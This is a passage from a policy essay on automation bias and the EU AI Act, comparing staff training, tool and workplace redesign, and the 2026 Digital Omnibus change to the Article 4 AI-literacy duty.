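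The claim that training also costs less is more doubtful. A vendor can change a screen once for all its customers, but if 300 banks each have 20 reviewers, 6,000 people need training, and so do their replacements. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) reviews 100 experiments on reducing bias and finds none that directly compared an intervention on the person with a change to the decision environment. Without such comparisons, it is hard to tell which approach prevents more errors for the same money.

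### From necessary to worth mandating

Training can be necessary without the law having to require it. Bank reviewers also need to be able to read, but no law has to make banks teach them, because banks already hire people who can. A mandate is worthwhile only if organisations are failing to provide the training, the mandate gets them to provide the right kind, and the training helps enough in real working conditions.

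The last requirement is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the bank gives the employee time for only five thorough checks a month instead of 50.

| Thorough checks a month | Wrong refusals found without the lesson | Wrong refusals found with the lesson | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The lesson makes each check two and a half times as productive in both cases, but it prevents ten times as many wrong refusals when she has ten times as many checks to make. It prevents none if she needs a manager's permission to overturn a refusal and the manager never gives it.

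This is a reason to prefer Article 26(2), which requires training together with authority and support, to Article 4 alone. A bank could comply with Article 4 by giving a good lesson to someone who has no time to use it. The lesson might still be worth its cost, since even 1.5 wrong refusals a month add up over a year and training is fairly cheap. But that doesn't follow from the modest claim that training is necessary. It depends on how much time the employee has and what the lesson contains.

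Mandating training too soon is also risky. Bengio and colleagues warn that policymakers who act on limited evidence can entrench ineffective measures. With training, the most likely result is that a bank asked about its oversight will point to its attendance records. This risk is more a reason to make the duty specific and revise it as evidence comes in than a reason to have no duty.

### Warnings and skills

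The most serious objection to training duties is that knowing about a bias rarely removes it. In his 1982 chapter *Debiasing*, Fischhoff reviewed the published studies on overconfidence and on hindsight bias, the tendency to exaggerate how foreseeable an event was, and found that both were hard to remove.

The chapter came out of a research programme for the US Navy. Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence* (1983), the programme's final report, reports that warning people about overconfidence, urging them to be careful and raising the stakes all failed to improve their judgment. Experts were not particularly immune to overconfidence in their own subjects unless they had also been trained in judgment.

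In one experiment in the programme, Sarah Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested eight academics who specialised in confidence judgments and so knew a great deal about overconfidence. The academics answered 500 general-knowledge questions and stated how confident they were in each answer. Their results were compared with those of 12 untrained people and 15 who had received training earlier. The untrained people were overconfident, as usual. The academics overcorrected and became underconfident, and they were still not very sensitive to which questions were hard.

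Eight people is a tiny sample, but the result is still useful. The academics had adjusted their general level of confidence, which one can do after reading that people are overconfident, but they had not become good at telling unreliable answers from reliable ones. Likewise, after the general warning, the employee overturned more refusals, whether they were right or wrong.

The reply to the objection is that a warning is a very poor example of training. Perceptronics reports that intensive training with personal feedback did improve judgment, in the laboratory and among weather forecasters. A forecaster who announces a 70 per cent chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and does this hundreds of times a year. Fasolo and colleagues similarly distinguish warnings, which only alert people to a possible error, from training, which can also teach them a way of thinking that counters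 it. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) found larger effects from games with practice and personal feedback than from videos.

This is a good reply, but it supports only limited expectations of training. Milkman, Chugh and Bazerman (2009), in *How Can Decision Making Be Improved?*, read Fischhoff's evidence less hopefully, as showing that warnings, descriptions of the bias and brief feedback achieved almost nothing, and that even intensive, personalised feedback brought only moderate improvement. The two readings are similar, and another review from the Navy programme concluded that training could improve the match between confidence and accuracy "only to a limited extent".

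The other technique that worked in the early studies was to make people write down reasons their answer might be wrong. Perceptronics classes this as a change to the task, since the experimenter demanded the reasons each time. A course could teach the habit, but employees would have to remember to use it at work. The exact instructions also seem to matter, since participants in a later experiment who had to give reasons both for and against their answers did no better.

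None of these early studies concerned automation bias, so they don't show whether training reduces it. They do suggest that a course should have the employee practise on files where the system is wrong and find out afterwards which ones she missed. Because the bank seldom learns that a refusal was a mistake, it would have to plant the errors itself. Bengio and colleagues mention a related proposal that organisations periodically test their staff or run "reliance drills" to detect over-reliance.

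The Bundesnetzagentur's non-binding curriculum contains some of this. Its first stage covers terminology, the history of AI and general risks, and is closer to a warning, although it suggests role play. Later stages cover the technology and risks of the particular system, then the person's own role, so a lesson on settled debts would fit there. The agency also recommends that organisations regularly evaluate whether their measures have met their objectives. If the bank did this by testing reviewers on planted errors, the evaluation would supply the feedback that the early warnings lacked.

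## The view that the tool and the workplace should change instead

Training relies on the employee to remember, with each file, that the system may be wrong. Its critics would rather have the vendor and the bank change whatever makes her forget. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, make the fullest legal case for this view. They criticize the awareness duty in Article 14(4)(b) and do not discuss the literacy duty in Article 4, but most of their argument also applies there because a literacy course also relies on what people know.

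### Who controls the causes

Automation bias occurs at the bank where the employee works, but the only provision that mentions it applies to the vendor. Laux and Ruschemeier attribute this to the Act's roots in product-safety law, which concentrates duties on whoever makes the product. The psychological research they cite lists many causes of the bias. The vendor controls the screen's design, how it presents information and what the instructions say, while the bank controls the workload, the working environment and how far it holds the employee accountable for her decisions. Tiredness and conscientiousness are personal to the employee, but the bank sets her hours and chose to hire her.

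Awareness does little to address most of these causes, but a lighter workload or a better-designed screen can reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore think the Act limits remedies unnecessarily by requiring only awareness.

They also see a considerable risk that vendors will read Article 14(4)(b) as a duty only to display a notice. Because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, they argue that authorities should judge an awareness measure by whether it works. They extend the duty to deployers through Article 26(2), as far as deployers control the causes of automation bias.

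If authorities penalise a vendor when overseers trust its system too much, but not when they trust it too little, the vendor has a reason to fill the screen with warnings about its proposals. The bank and its customers then lose out when reviewers reject correct proposals, as reviewers did after the general warning. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted such errors to keep humans in charge of decisions.

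Article 6(3) also leaves a gap before Article 14 applies, because it lets the provider of a system in a listed high-risk area assess for itself that the system poses no significant risk. The provider can do this, for instance, if the system is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. This exemption relies on people exercising independent judgment, but automation bias may lead them to follow a system that is only meant to support them. Laux and Ruschemeier propose requiring providers to address the bias in this self-assessment.

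### Why awareness is hard to enforce

Suppose a refused applicant complains that an employee simply followed the system. The employee's awareness of automation bias is a state of mind, and one bad decision is poor evidence of it. An authority would need to examine many of the employee's decisions and ideally compare them with those of reviewers working without the system. Laux and Ruschemeier think that re-enacting the work as an experiment would usually cost too much. There is also no standard test for automation bias, and psychologists still dispute how well the best-known test for a different bias, unconscious prejudice, predicts behaviour.

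Expert witnesses can review the conditions of the work, including what the bank told its reviewers and the times in the system's log. If the log shows that the employee confirmed most refusals within 15 seconds, an expert can reasonably conclude that she was not reading the files.

Proof also requires knowing the right answer. The letter about the settled debt provides it, but many oversight decisions have no such evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from hiring, in which the vendor considers a result unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the best-performing group's rate. If the system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview, the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's and the result fails the vendor's test. The employer may still judge the process fair, and EU discrimination law relies less on such statistics than the vendor does. Whether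 an overseer was wrong to accept the result therefore depends on whose standard applies.

These difficulties count heavily against a duty defined by a state of mind, but much less against one defined by facts an inspector can see, such as the number of files per day or whether the screen hides the proposal until the employee has decided. Enforcement is therefore a reason to regulate the tool and the workplace, whether or not awareness works.

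Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that one list of such facts could suit every high-risk system, so they want the Act's harmonised standards to refer instead to the "state of research" on how people work with AI. European standards bodies draft these technical documents at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. Providers, and ideally deployers too, would then have to keep up with the evidence on the causes of automation bias and its remedies. The clause would also cover other biases, including algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate.

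The most demanding version would require testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias before use. Laux and Ruschemeier expect little willingness to pay for this and offer a checklist verified by psychologists as a cheaper alternative. Either would be better than a notice. But a clause that relies on research would be unclear wherever the research is unclear, and a vendor could choose the studies that suit its product. Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge the scientific uncertainty and the risk that industry will capture the standards. They chose standards partly because they thought the Act was unlikely to be amended soon. The EU amended it a year later but did not change the wording of Article 14.

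### False assurance

An oversight rule can do harm even if every overseer does some good, because other people make decisions on the assumption that the rule works. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people cannot perform the oversight the policies require. In Green's view, the policies therefore legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms by offering a false sense of security without fixing the algorithms' flaws.

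The bank's figures show how this could happen. Suppose an authority would accept the credit-scoring system only if no more than 5 per cent of its proposed refusals ended as wrong refusals. The system fails on its own, because 20 per cent of its proposals are wrong. The bank answers that a trained employee reviews every one. If the authority assumes that she catches nine wrong refusals in ten, it expects 2 per cent to get through and accepts the system. In fact she catches 16 of 40, and 12 per cent get through. She has prevented 16 wrong refusals, but if nobody had promised a human check, the authority would have rejected the system and prevented all 40. (The people deciding in its place would have made some errors of their own.)

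Green was writing about governments, where the pattern has continued. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) writes that human review is becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector rules. Spatola thinks the assumption behind this deserves much closer scrutiny.

Under European data-protection law, a decision can count as automated even if a person reviews it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the final decision on a loan rested decisively on the automated score, even if a person could decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a bank could comply with Articles 14(4)(b) and 26(2) of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under Article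 22. An employee's certificate from a literacy course would not be a defence if the employee in practice confirmed whatever the system proposed.

The false-assurance argument is a reason to measure a check before relying on it. It does not prove that oversight is worthless, and it applies equally to a redesigned screen that everyone assumes is effective. If the authority had tested the employee on files with planted errors, it would have used her real detection rate of 40 per cent instead of the 90 per cent it assumed.

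### Deciding before seeing the advice

The best-studied change to the tool is cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. The idea comes from fields such as aviation and medicine, where a doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. The usual version for AI is to have people record their own decision before they see the tool's advice.

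*To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an early test in which 199 members of the public looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI suggested replacements and identified the right ingredient three times in four. Some designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing designs made participants choose first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click to see it. The table gives the results for identifying the ingredient to remove.

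| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right answer when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right answer over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The three forcing designs reduced overreliance by a quarter, though people still did much better without any AI on the questions it got wrong. On a stricter measure that also counted the choice of replacement, the reduction was too small to rule out chance. The designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no particular reason to prefer making people decide before they see the AI's advice over simply delaying the advice.

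Overall accuracy hardly changed, even though people caught many more errors. Under each design, participants answered nine questions where the AI was right and three where it was wrong. Given this split, the rounded averages imply that accuracy when the AI was right was roughly 72 per cent with the immediate designs and 67 per cent with the forcing designs. This suggests that forcing also made people reject some good advice.

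Forcing also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who do not, although both groups identified the right ingredient more often with forcing when the AI was wrong. If a bank introduced forcing, the reviewers who already did best might therefore benefit most.

Later results are mixed. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the interventions with a positive influence on reliance, but 20 of their 22 studies used novices. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations in that study. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models, notes that some studies found forcing could worsen automation bias.

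The effect of a prompt seems to depend on what it makes people think about. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI set out a plan and produced a draft. One prompt had them look for the assumptions behind the plan, and another had them consider how the result would change if a key step were different. The prompt about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental load. Combining the two may have been useless or even harmful. At the bank, asking "What does this refusal assume about the debt?" might work better than asking "Are you sure?"

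However, making people work harder is not always the better design. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which leave people to fill in the rest, in one study on finding shortest paths and another on correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. A likely reason is that full answers to these problems are quick to check. *AI Watchdog* reports that, in five experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone. This favours showing the settlement letter beside the proposed refusal rather than adding a paragraph on how the system weighs debts.

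Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a procedure with several steps, in which participants usually decided before they saw the advice. This helps researchers measure reliance, but it is also a forcing design, so overreliance may well be higher in workplaces where the system's proposal is on the screen from the start.

### Nudges and wording

A nudge changes how a tool presents a choice while leaving people free to decide. Qazi and colleagues, who had earlier tested how AI-trained physicians respond to wrong advice, tested a nudge in a 2026 trial. They gave 72 physicians, again all trained in AI, six written patient cases and planted errors in the AI's advice on three of them. The nudge combined the model's accuracy on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, with a colour-coded rating for each case. It improved performance by 7.6 points (95 per cent confidence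 interval 1.4 to 13.9), so it probably helped, but the benefit could be anything from very small to substantial.

This is the most relevant evidence for the redesign view, because the participants were professionals who already had the training that a literacy duty might give them. It is less clear how much the same nudge would help a bank. The advice was wrong in half the physicians' cases, so a physician who rejected one more piece of advice at random had an even chance of being right. At the bank the chance would be one in five, so a nudge there would have to be much more selective to do any good.

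The colours also have to be accurate. A system that counts settled debts as unpaid may assign high confidence to its error and mark the refusal green, giving the employee one more reason not to open the file. Raees and Papangelis include showing an AI's uncertainty in their list of interventions with no effect. The physicians' nudge combined two kinds of information, so the overall gain does not show which of them helped.

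The wording of an accuracy figure can also affect users' decisions. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute gave participants in a medical task the AI's error rate, described either as its accuracy or as its risk of error. Emphasising the risk of error better protected participants' decisions from the AI's bias. A vendor could change "80 per cent accurate" on the screen to "wrong in one case in five" at no extra cost.

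An AI tool can also describe a case without recommending an action. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose between medical and police help for people in mental-health crises. Their decisions were unbiased without AI advice. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the system gave the same kind of information as a descriptive flag, their decisions stayed unbiased.

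The bank's system could likewise display "credit record shows an unpaid debt" instead of "refuse". The employee would then know what to verify and would draw the conclusion herself. But she may also give the flag less weight when it is right, so the bank would have to measure under-reliance as well.

### Changing the work around the tool

The bank can change a good deal about how its staff work without changing the software. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) collect such measures in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* for people who supervise AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction. They argue that prolonged supervision reduces the attention and skill it requires, so an overseer who was competent in January may be less so by June. Their remedies include enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without AI and an end to productivity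 targets that discourage scrutiny. They would also bar people from giving approvals that benefit them. The bank, for example, could stop an employee from reviewing refusals if her bonus depends on how fast the queue clears.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting errors. If the employee misses several, the bank can give her a break, move her to other work or retrain her. They point out that these measures keep working when an overseer's judgment is failing, whereas a lesson depends on that judgment. They also admit that tracking how long each person takes and how often she disagrees is workplace surveillance, and that a manager could use the data to judge her performance. Once she knows that the bank counts disagreements, she may overturn a few refusals just to look attentive.

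Incentives can also change behaviour. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people had access to AI advice that was usually wrong. When the researchers paid for accuracy, participants sought the advice less and answered more accurately. But payment did not significantly weaken the advice's effect on their willingness to say "I don't know". With AI available, they still almost never declined to answer. Rewards for accuracy are also harder to arrange at a bank than in an experiment, because a bank rarely learns which loan refusals were wrong.

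A tool designed without regard for working conditions may achieve nothing. In Psychiatric Times (2026), a psychiatrist in training describes how a nurse swiped away a colour-coded risk dashboard without looking at it. The nurse had four deteriorating patients and a fifth who was refusing medication. This is one anecdote, but it shows how a nudge that helped physicians with six written cases could fail on a busy ward.

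### How far redesign can replace training

Supporters of training can fairly reply that every physician in the nudge trial had already received AI training, so the trial shows what a nudge adds to training but not whether it could replace training. Testing that would require comparing physicians given training alone, the nudge alone, both or neither. If the nudge worked only for people who understood what benchmark accuracy means, the trial would also be evidence for training.

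Other experiments partly address this. The people who chose meal ingredients in *To Trust or to Think* received a practice question but no course on AI, and cognitive forcing still reduced their overreliance by one measure. The descriptive flags also helped non-experts. Design can therefore help people without training. However, none of these experiments compared a redesign with a good course, and results from choosing meal ingredients may not carry over to decisions such as refusing a loan.

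Another reply is that people may reject tools that slow them down. In *To Trust or to Think*, participants performed best on the AI's errors in the conditions they liked and trusted least. People in the study by Ghosh and colleagues considered the prompt about changing a step more helpful, although the prompt about assumptions worked better. A bank that asks its staff which product they prefer could buy the less effective one. This makes voluntary redesign harder but strengthens the case for requiring it by law.

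Deciding first also takes time. If the employee has to reach her own verdict on all 200 proposed refusals, and a proper reading takes ten minutes, she needs about 33 hours a month. In the earlier example she had just over eight hours, enough for 50 such checks. That leaves two and a half minutes for each file, and her first verdict may be little better than a guess. Even if the vendor changes the tool to hide the proposal, only the bank can give her enough time to read each file properly.

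The bank often cannot change the software it buys. A large bank may be able to demand in its contract that the software hide its proposal, but a small lender usually has to take the product as it is, and neither can do much about the design of a general-purpose chatbot. This supports Laux and Ruschemeier's complaint that each side controls only some of the causes. Mitchell and colleagues want better tools, but for the same reason they reject the idea that tools alone are enough. Their list still includes training, such as practice in recognising the errors an AI is likely to make and in noticing when one's own attention is fading.

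The redesign view is strongest where somebody already knows the system's fault. If the vendor discovers that its system counts settled debts as unpaid, it should correct the system. The correction helps every customer at once and makes a lesson about that fault unnecessary, though the lesson is a useful stopgap until then. Nobody can teach or warn employees about a fault that nobody has discovered. An employee who reads the file and decides before seeing the system's conclusion still has some protection against such faults, provided that she understands lending well enough to reach a sound verdict.

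A bank that cannot have the AI system's proposal hidden from the overseer could train her to form her own view before looking at it. Similar training for clinicians has had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental-health professionals trained in debiasing strategies made fewer diagnostic errors on written cases. In another study, teaching forcing strategies to medical students did not reduce their errors on computer-based cases.

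## The view that AI literacy should be supported rather than imposed

Someone can want staff to learn about AI and still oppose a law that makes employers teach them. On this view, governments should offer courses, guidance and examples, and let each organisation decide what its people need. The European Commission took this position in November 2025, when it proposed repealing the literacy duty in Article 4 nine months after it began to apply. The dispute that followed led to the weaker duty now in force.

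### From amendment to proposed repeal

The Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no literacy duty. The European Parliament added one in its amendments of June 2023. Parliament wanted the EU and the Member States to promote AI literacy across sectors, and providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level among their staff. It also specified that teaching should cover basic notions and skills about AI systems, including their risks and benefits. In negotiations, Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, kept the duty on providers and deployers but softened it with the words "to their best extent". They left the promotion of literacy by the EU and the Member States out of Article 4.

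The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the analysis that accompanied the Omnibus proposal, stresses that Parliament added the AI literacy duty too late for the Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act to cover it.

The Commission has proposed that it and the Member States "encourage" organisations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy (William Fry, *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals*, 2025). A bank that ignored this encouragement would not be breaking the law. The Commission left unchanged Article 26(2), the competence duty for overseers of high-risk systems.

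### The case for encouragement

The European Commission's main complaint about Article 4, in the slides it showed to national governments (*Digital Omnibus*, 2025), was that the duty was vague. Companies had told officials that authorities would have wide discretion to decide what counted as a "sufficient level" of AI literacy, and that this deterred the companies from using AI.

An accountancy firm might have 12 employees who draft letters with a chatbot. The owner has already shown them that it invents facts, but she cannot tell whether an inspector would accept this as sufficient, so she also buys a certificate course for €1,000 a year. If the course teaches them nothing new, it may help her satisfy an inspector, but it does not reduce the risk from the chatbot's errors. Such spending may have been common. The Commission surveyed companies in the AI Pact, which had pledged to follow parts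 of the Act early. Of those that answered, 54 per cent reported extra costs from the uncertainty, even though they had been promoting AI literacy before the duty existed.

The Commission also objected to applying one duty to very different organisations. The accountancy firm, the bank and a developer of medical AI all had to reach a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. The Commission's proposal describes this as a one-size-fits-all solution and therefore ineffective. A copy of the proposal is in *Euroopa Komisjoni digiõiguse lihtsustamise Omnibus pakett* (2025), a file from Estonia's Government Office (Riigikantselei).

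A good economic argument for treating some literacy as a public task is that thousands of small firms need to know much the same things about chatbots. If 1,000 of them each pay €1,000 a year for similar courses, the total is €1 million a year, and a public body could probably make one free course for much less. When the Commission asked small and medium-sized companies what would most reduce the burden of the AI Act, 33 per cent chose templates and toolkits and 23 per cent chose staff training. ACT's *Digital Omnibus Position Paper* (2026), from a trade association for app developers, favours practical resources and clear guidance over ill-defined duties, particularly for firms with no compliance team.

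But a public course can teach only what many organisations have in common, such as why chatbots invent facts. Only the bank or its vendor would know that the employee's system counts settled debts as unpaid, so a public course could not teach her this. In the invented figures, that specific lesson improved her decisions, while the general warning made them worse. Governments are therefore best placed to provide general literacy, which probably does the least to reduce automation bias.

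The last argument was that Article 4 duplicated other duties. *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists avoiding overlap with the competence duties for high-risk systems among the aims of the change. The Commission also emphasised that training obligations for deployers of high-risk systems would remain. On this account, repeal would remove little protection where mistakes matter most, because a bank, for example, would still need a competent person to oversee its credit scoring.

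### The case for keeping the duty

The EU's data-protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS, replied in January 2026 that they supported the aim of simplifying the Act, provided that this did not lower the protection of fundamental rights. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of their joint opinion, they wanted any new public task under Article 4 to complement, not replace, the responsibilities of the organisations that develop and use AI. Their argument is about control, since the Commission can publish a course but cannot decide which of the bank's employees take it or whether they have time to.

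The European Parliament also opposed the change. It proposed to keep the duty on providers and deployers but make it proportionate to their activity. That would largely answer the accountancy firm's complaint without releasing the bank from the duty. Two parliamentary committees adopted their joint report on the Omnibus on 18 March 2026, according to Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026).

ACT welcomed the Commission's proposal but agreed that EU initiatives should "complement, not replace" the responsibility of organisations. Both sides thought that a bank should make sure its staff understood its AI systems, but they disagreed about whether the law should require it.

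That disagreement matters when the interests of the bank and its applicants diverge. In the earlier example, a course that was worth €7,000 to everyone combined lost the bank €3,000. Encouragement does not change those figures. A free public course would change them, but only if it covered the system's particular faults. The case for encouragement is much stronger for firms that suffer from their own AI mistakes, such as an accountancy firm that loses clients over bad letters, than for firms whose mistakes harm other people.

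Civil society mostly argued about the Omnibus as a whole. In the Commission's consultations, NGOs, trade unions and citizens warned against weakening the AI Act's protections. The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank, objected in *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* that the Commission had presented substantive changes as technical ones and had not properly assessed their effects.

### Where the governments stood

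In February 2026 the Council's presidency circulated a second compromise draft that kept the Commission's approach. It added that encouragement should take European digital skills frameworks into account, and that duties such as the one in Article 26(2) would still apply. *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (Council of the EU, 2026) contains the replies of 21 governments.

Only Estonia and Ireland commented on the recital that explained the literacy change. Estonia opposed moving the duty to the Member States and the Commission. It argued that AI literacy was necessary for competitiveness and relevant to every role. It also argued that public bodies should help organisations, especially small ones, develop it, and that the solution "does not have to be one-size-fits-all". Ireland asked for guidance on what the change would mean for Member States and their supervisory authorities.

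AI literacy does not seem to have been a priority for most governments. None of the seven that made general comments on the draft mentioned it in those comments. They wrote mainly about deadlines for the high-risk rules and a proposed ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without consent. Denmark was positive about the draft overall, and Finland did not support additions, such as new bans, that would delay the law's adoption until closer to the start of August.

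### The compromise and its reasons

The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March. The negotiators had planned their last session for 28 April but did not agree on a text until May. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and the regulation is dated 8 July 2026.

| Version | Providers and deployers | Commission and Member States |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament's amendments, June 2023 | Ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy | Promote AI literacy |
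| AI Act, June 2024 | Ensure a sufficient level "to their best extent" | No task in Article 4 |
| Commission's proposal, November 2025 | No duty | Encourage organisations to ensure a sufficient level |
| Digital Omnibus, July 2026 | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy | Support organisations' efforts |

The result resembles Parliament's 2023 structure, with tasks for both organisations and public bodies, but the duty on organisations is much weaker. Parliament and the data-protection authorities succeeded in keeping a duty, but the Commission got the "sufficient level" wording removed. The new wording is also close to Estonia's suggestion.

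Recital 8 sets out the official reasons. The European Parliament and Council took much of it from the Commission's proposal, although the Commission had argued for repealing the duty and they were only softening it. They deleted the Commission's claim that the duty was "ineffective in achieving the objective". They replaced its criticism of a one-size-fits-all solution with the statement that "stringent obligations" to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy would not suit every provider and deployer. They also left out the presidency's sentence about Article 26(2), so the final recital does not rely on the overlap argument.

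"Stringent" does not describe the old duty well. It required organisations to act only to their "best extent", and it did not require the same training from an accountancy firm as from a bank. In the Commission's own view, it did not require organisations to measure employees' knowledge either. If a strict duty suits some organisations but not others, the obvious remedy is to keep it for those it suits, but Parliament and the Council relaxed it for everyone.

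They also kept the Commission's statement that AI literacy should be a strategic priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions". This is a hope about how organisations will behave, and it is least likely to be met at a bank whose mistakes mostly harm applicants rather than the bank itself.

The remaining argument in the recital is that data showed an additional burden, particularly for smaller companies.

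### What the burden figure rests on

The Commission estimated that replacing the duty with encouragement would save companies up to €222.75 million a year. This was between half and three-quarters of the savings it expected from the AI part of the Omnibus, depending on how much the delay to the high-risk rules would save.

The Commission started with the EU's roughly 1.65 million companies with ten or more employees. Of these, 13.5 per cent use AI, which gives 222,750 companies. The Commission then assumed that the duty cost each of them €1,000 a year on top of what they would have spent on training anyway.

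The first two numbers come from official statistics, but the €1,000 is a guess. The only systematic data on what the duty cost came from the AI Pact survey, which ran for two weeks in September 2025 and received 44 responses. The published percentages imply that 37 companies answered the question about extra costs and that 20 of them reported some. Of the 36 that apparently answered the question about the amount, 13 chose the band from zero to €10,000 a year and ten gave a higher figure. Officials reasoned that the true average must be far lower, because large companies were overrepresented in the survey and have more people to train. That is sensible, but it doesn't support €1,000 in particular. The saving would be about €45 million at €200 per company and about €1.1 billion at €5,000.

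Other figures came from a round table with ten participants from business and two civil-society organisations. One company had spent €100,000 to €150,000 on literacy training, and another had received quotes of €70,000 to €100,000. These appear to be total costs. They do not measure how much the companies would have saved without the duty, because the Commission expected companies to keep training staff voluntarily.

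The evidence is weakest on small firms, although they are central to the argument. The Commission did not break down the cost of the literacy duty by company size, and its estimate leaves out companies with fewer than ten employees, which the duty also covered. It is still plausible that the duty burdens small firms more, because working out what a vague law requires is partly a fixed cost. A cost of €1,000 is €83 per employee in a firm of 12 but €1 per employee in a firm of 1,000. This is a stronger argument for clear guidance or an exemption for small firms than for repealing the duty for large ones.

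The calculation also omits benefits. The Jacques Delors Centre called the projected savings for the whole package overly simplistic and one-sided, which also fairly describes the literacy estimate. In the earlier example, each wrong refusal cost the bank and the applicant €1,200 together, so a duty costing €1,000 a year would be worthwhile if it prevented one wrong refusal a year. At the accountancy firm, the same €1,000 might prevent nothing worse than an embarrassing letter. An average cost does not show whether the duty was worthwhile in either place.

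The figure also doesn't show what the final law will save, because the Commission calculated it for a full repeal and companies must still take measures. If uncertainty caused the extra cost, much of it may disappear, because companies no longer have to reach an undefined level of literacy. But it is unclear what counts as a measure that "supports the development" of literacy, so some uncertainty will remain until the Commission publishes its practical examples.

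### Whether the duties overlap

The argument that Article 4 overlaps with Article 26(2) is correct for a narrow group, the overseers covered by Article 26(2). Once Article 26(2) applies to a bank's new credit-scoring system, for example, it requires the overseer to have competence and training, and Article 4 adds almost nothing for that person.

The argument that Article 4 overlaps with another competence duty fails for most other people who use AI at work. In its impact assessment for the original Act, the Commission estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications would be high-risk. If the figure is 10 per cent, nine applications in ten have no competence duty for Article 4 to overlap with. Even for high-risk systems, Article 26(2) covers only the deployer's overseers, not the vendor's developers or a colleague who uses the output without overseeing the system.

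The boundary also depends partly on the vendor. If the vendor uses the self-assessment in Article 6(3) to exempt its system, its customers have no duty under Article 26(2). The Commission proposed to stop registering these systems in the EU's public database. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Austrian Chamber of Labour's Brussels office, objects that this would remove transparency and public accountability. The change would also have made it harder to see how many systems were outside the competence duty.

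The timing was a bigger problem, because Article 26(2) did not yet apply when the Commission cited it as the remaining safeguard, and the Commission asked to postpone it in the same proposal. If the Council and Parliament had accepted the repeal in July 2026, a bank would have had no literacy or overseer competence duty for its credit-scoring staff until December 2027. For systems already on the market by then, the gap would usually have lasted until their design changed significantly.

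The overlap argument is also hard to reconcile with the savings estimate. If Article 26(2) already required the same training, repealing Article 4 would save a company little, because it would have to pay for the training anyway. The €222.75 million comes mostly from companies without high-risk systems, for which the two duties don't overlap. Where they overlap, the extra cost is likely to be small, since one good course on the credit-scoring system could satisfy both.

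### Automation bias and evidence in the debate

The EU institutions hardly mentioned automation bias in their reasons for changing Article 4. Neither the Commission's analysis of the AI amendments nor recital 8 discusses it. The Omnibus often uses the word "bias", but to mean unfairness in an AI system's output, such as discrimination against a group. Governments argued in detail about when companies could process sensitive personal data to correct that problem, but that debate did not cover employees who accept a biased output because the system proposed it.

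The Commission's officials reported a "finding" that the literacy duty did not achieve its objective, but they cited no test of what employees had learned and no comparison of their decisions before and after training. The consultations had asked companies about costs and obstacles. The answers can show that a duty is unpopular or confusing, but not that it fails to teach anyone. It was also too early to tell, because the duty had applied for nine months and national authorities would not be able to supervise it until August 2026.

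The duty's defenders did not fill this gap. The data-protection authorities based their case on the responsibility of organisations, and Estonia based its case on competitiveness. Both can be good reasons for a literacy duty even if it has no effect on automation bias, but neither is relevant to whether a trained employee is any more likely to open the file and find the letter about the settled debt.

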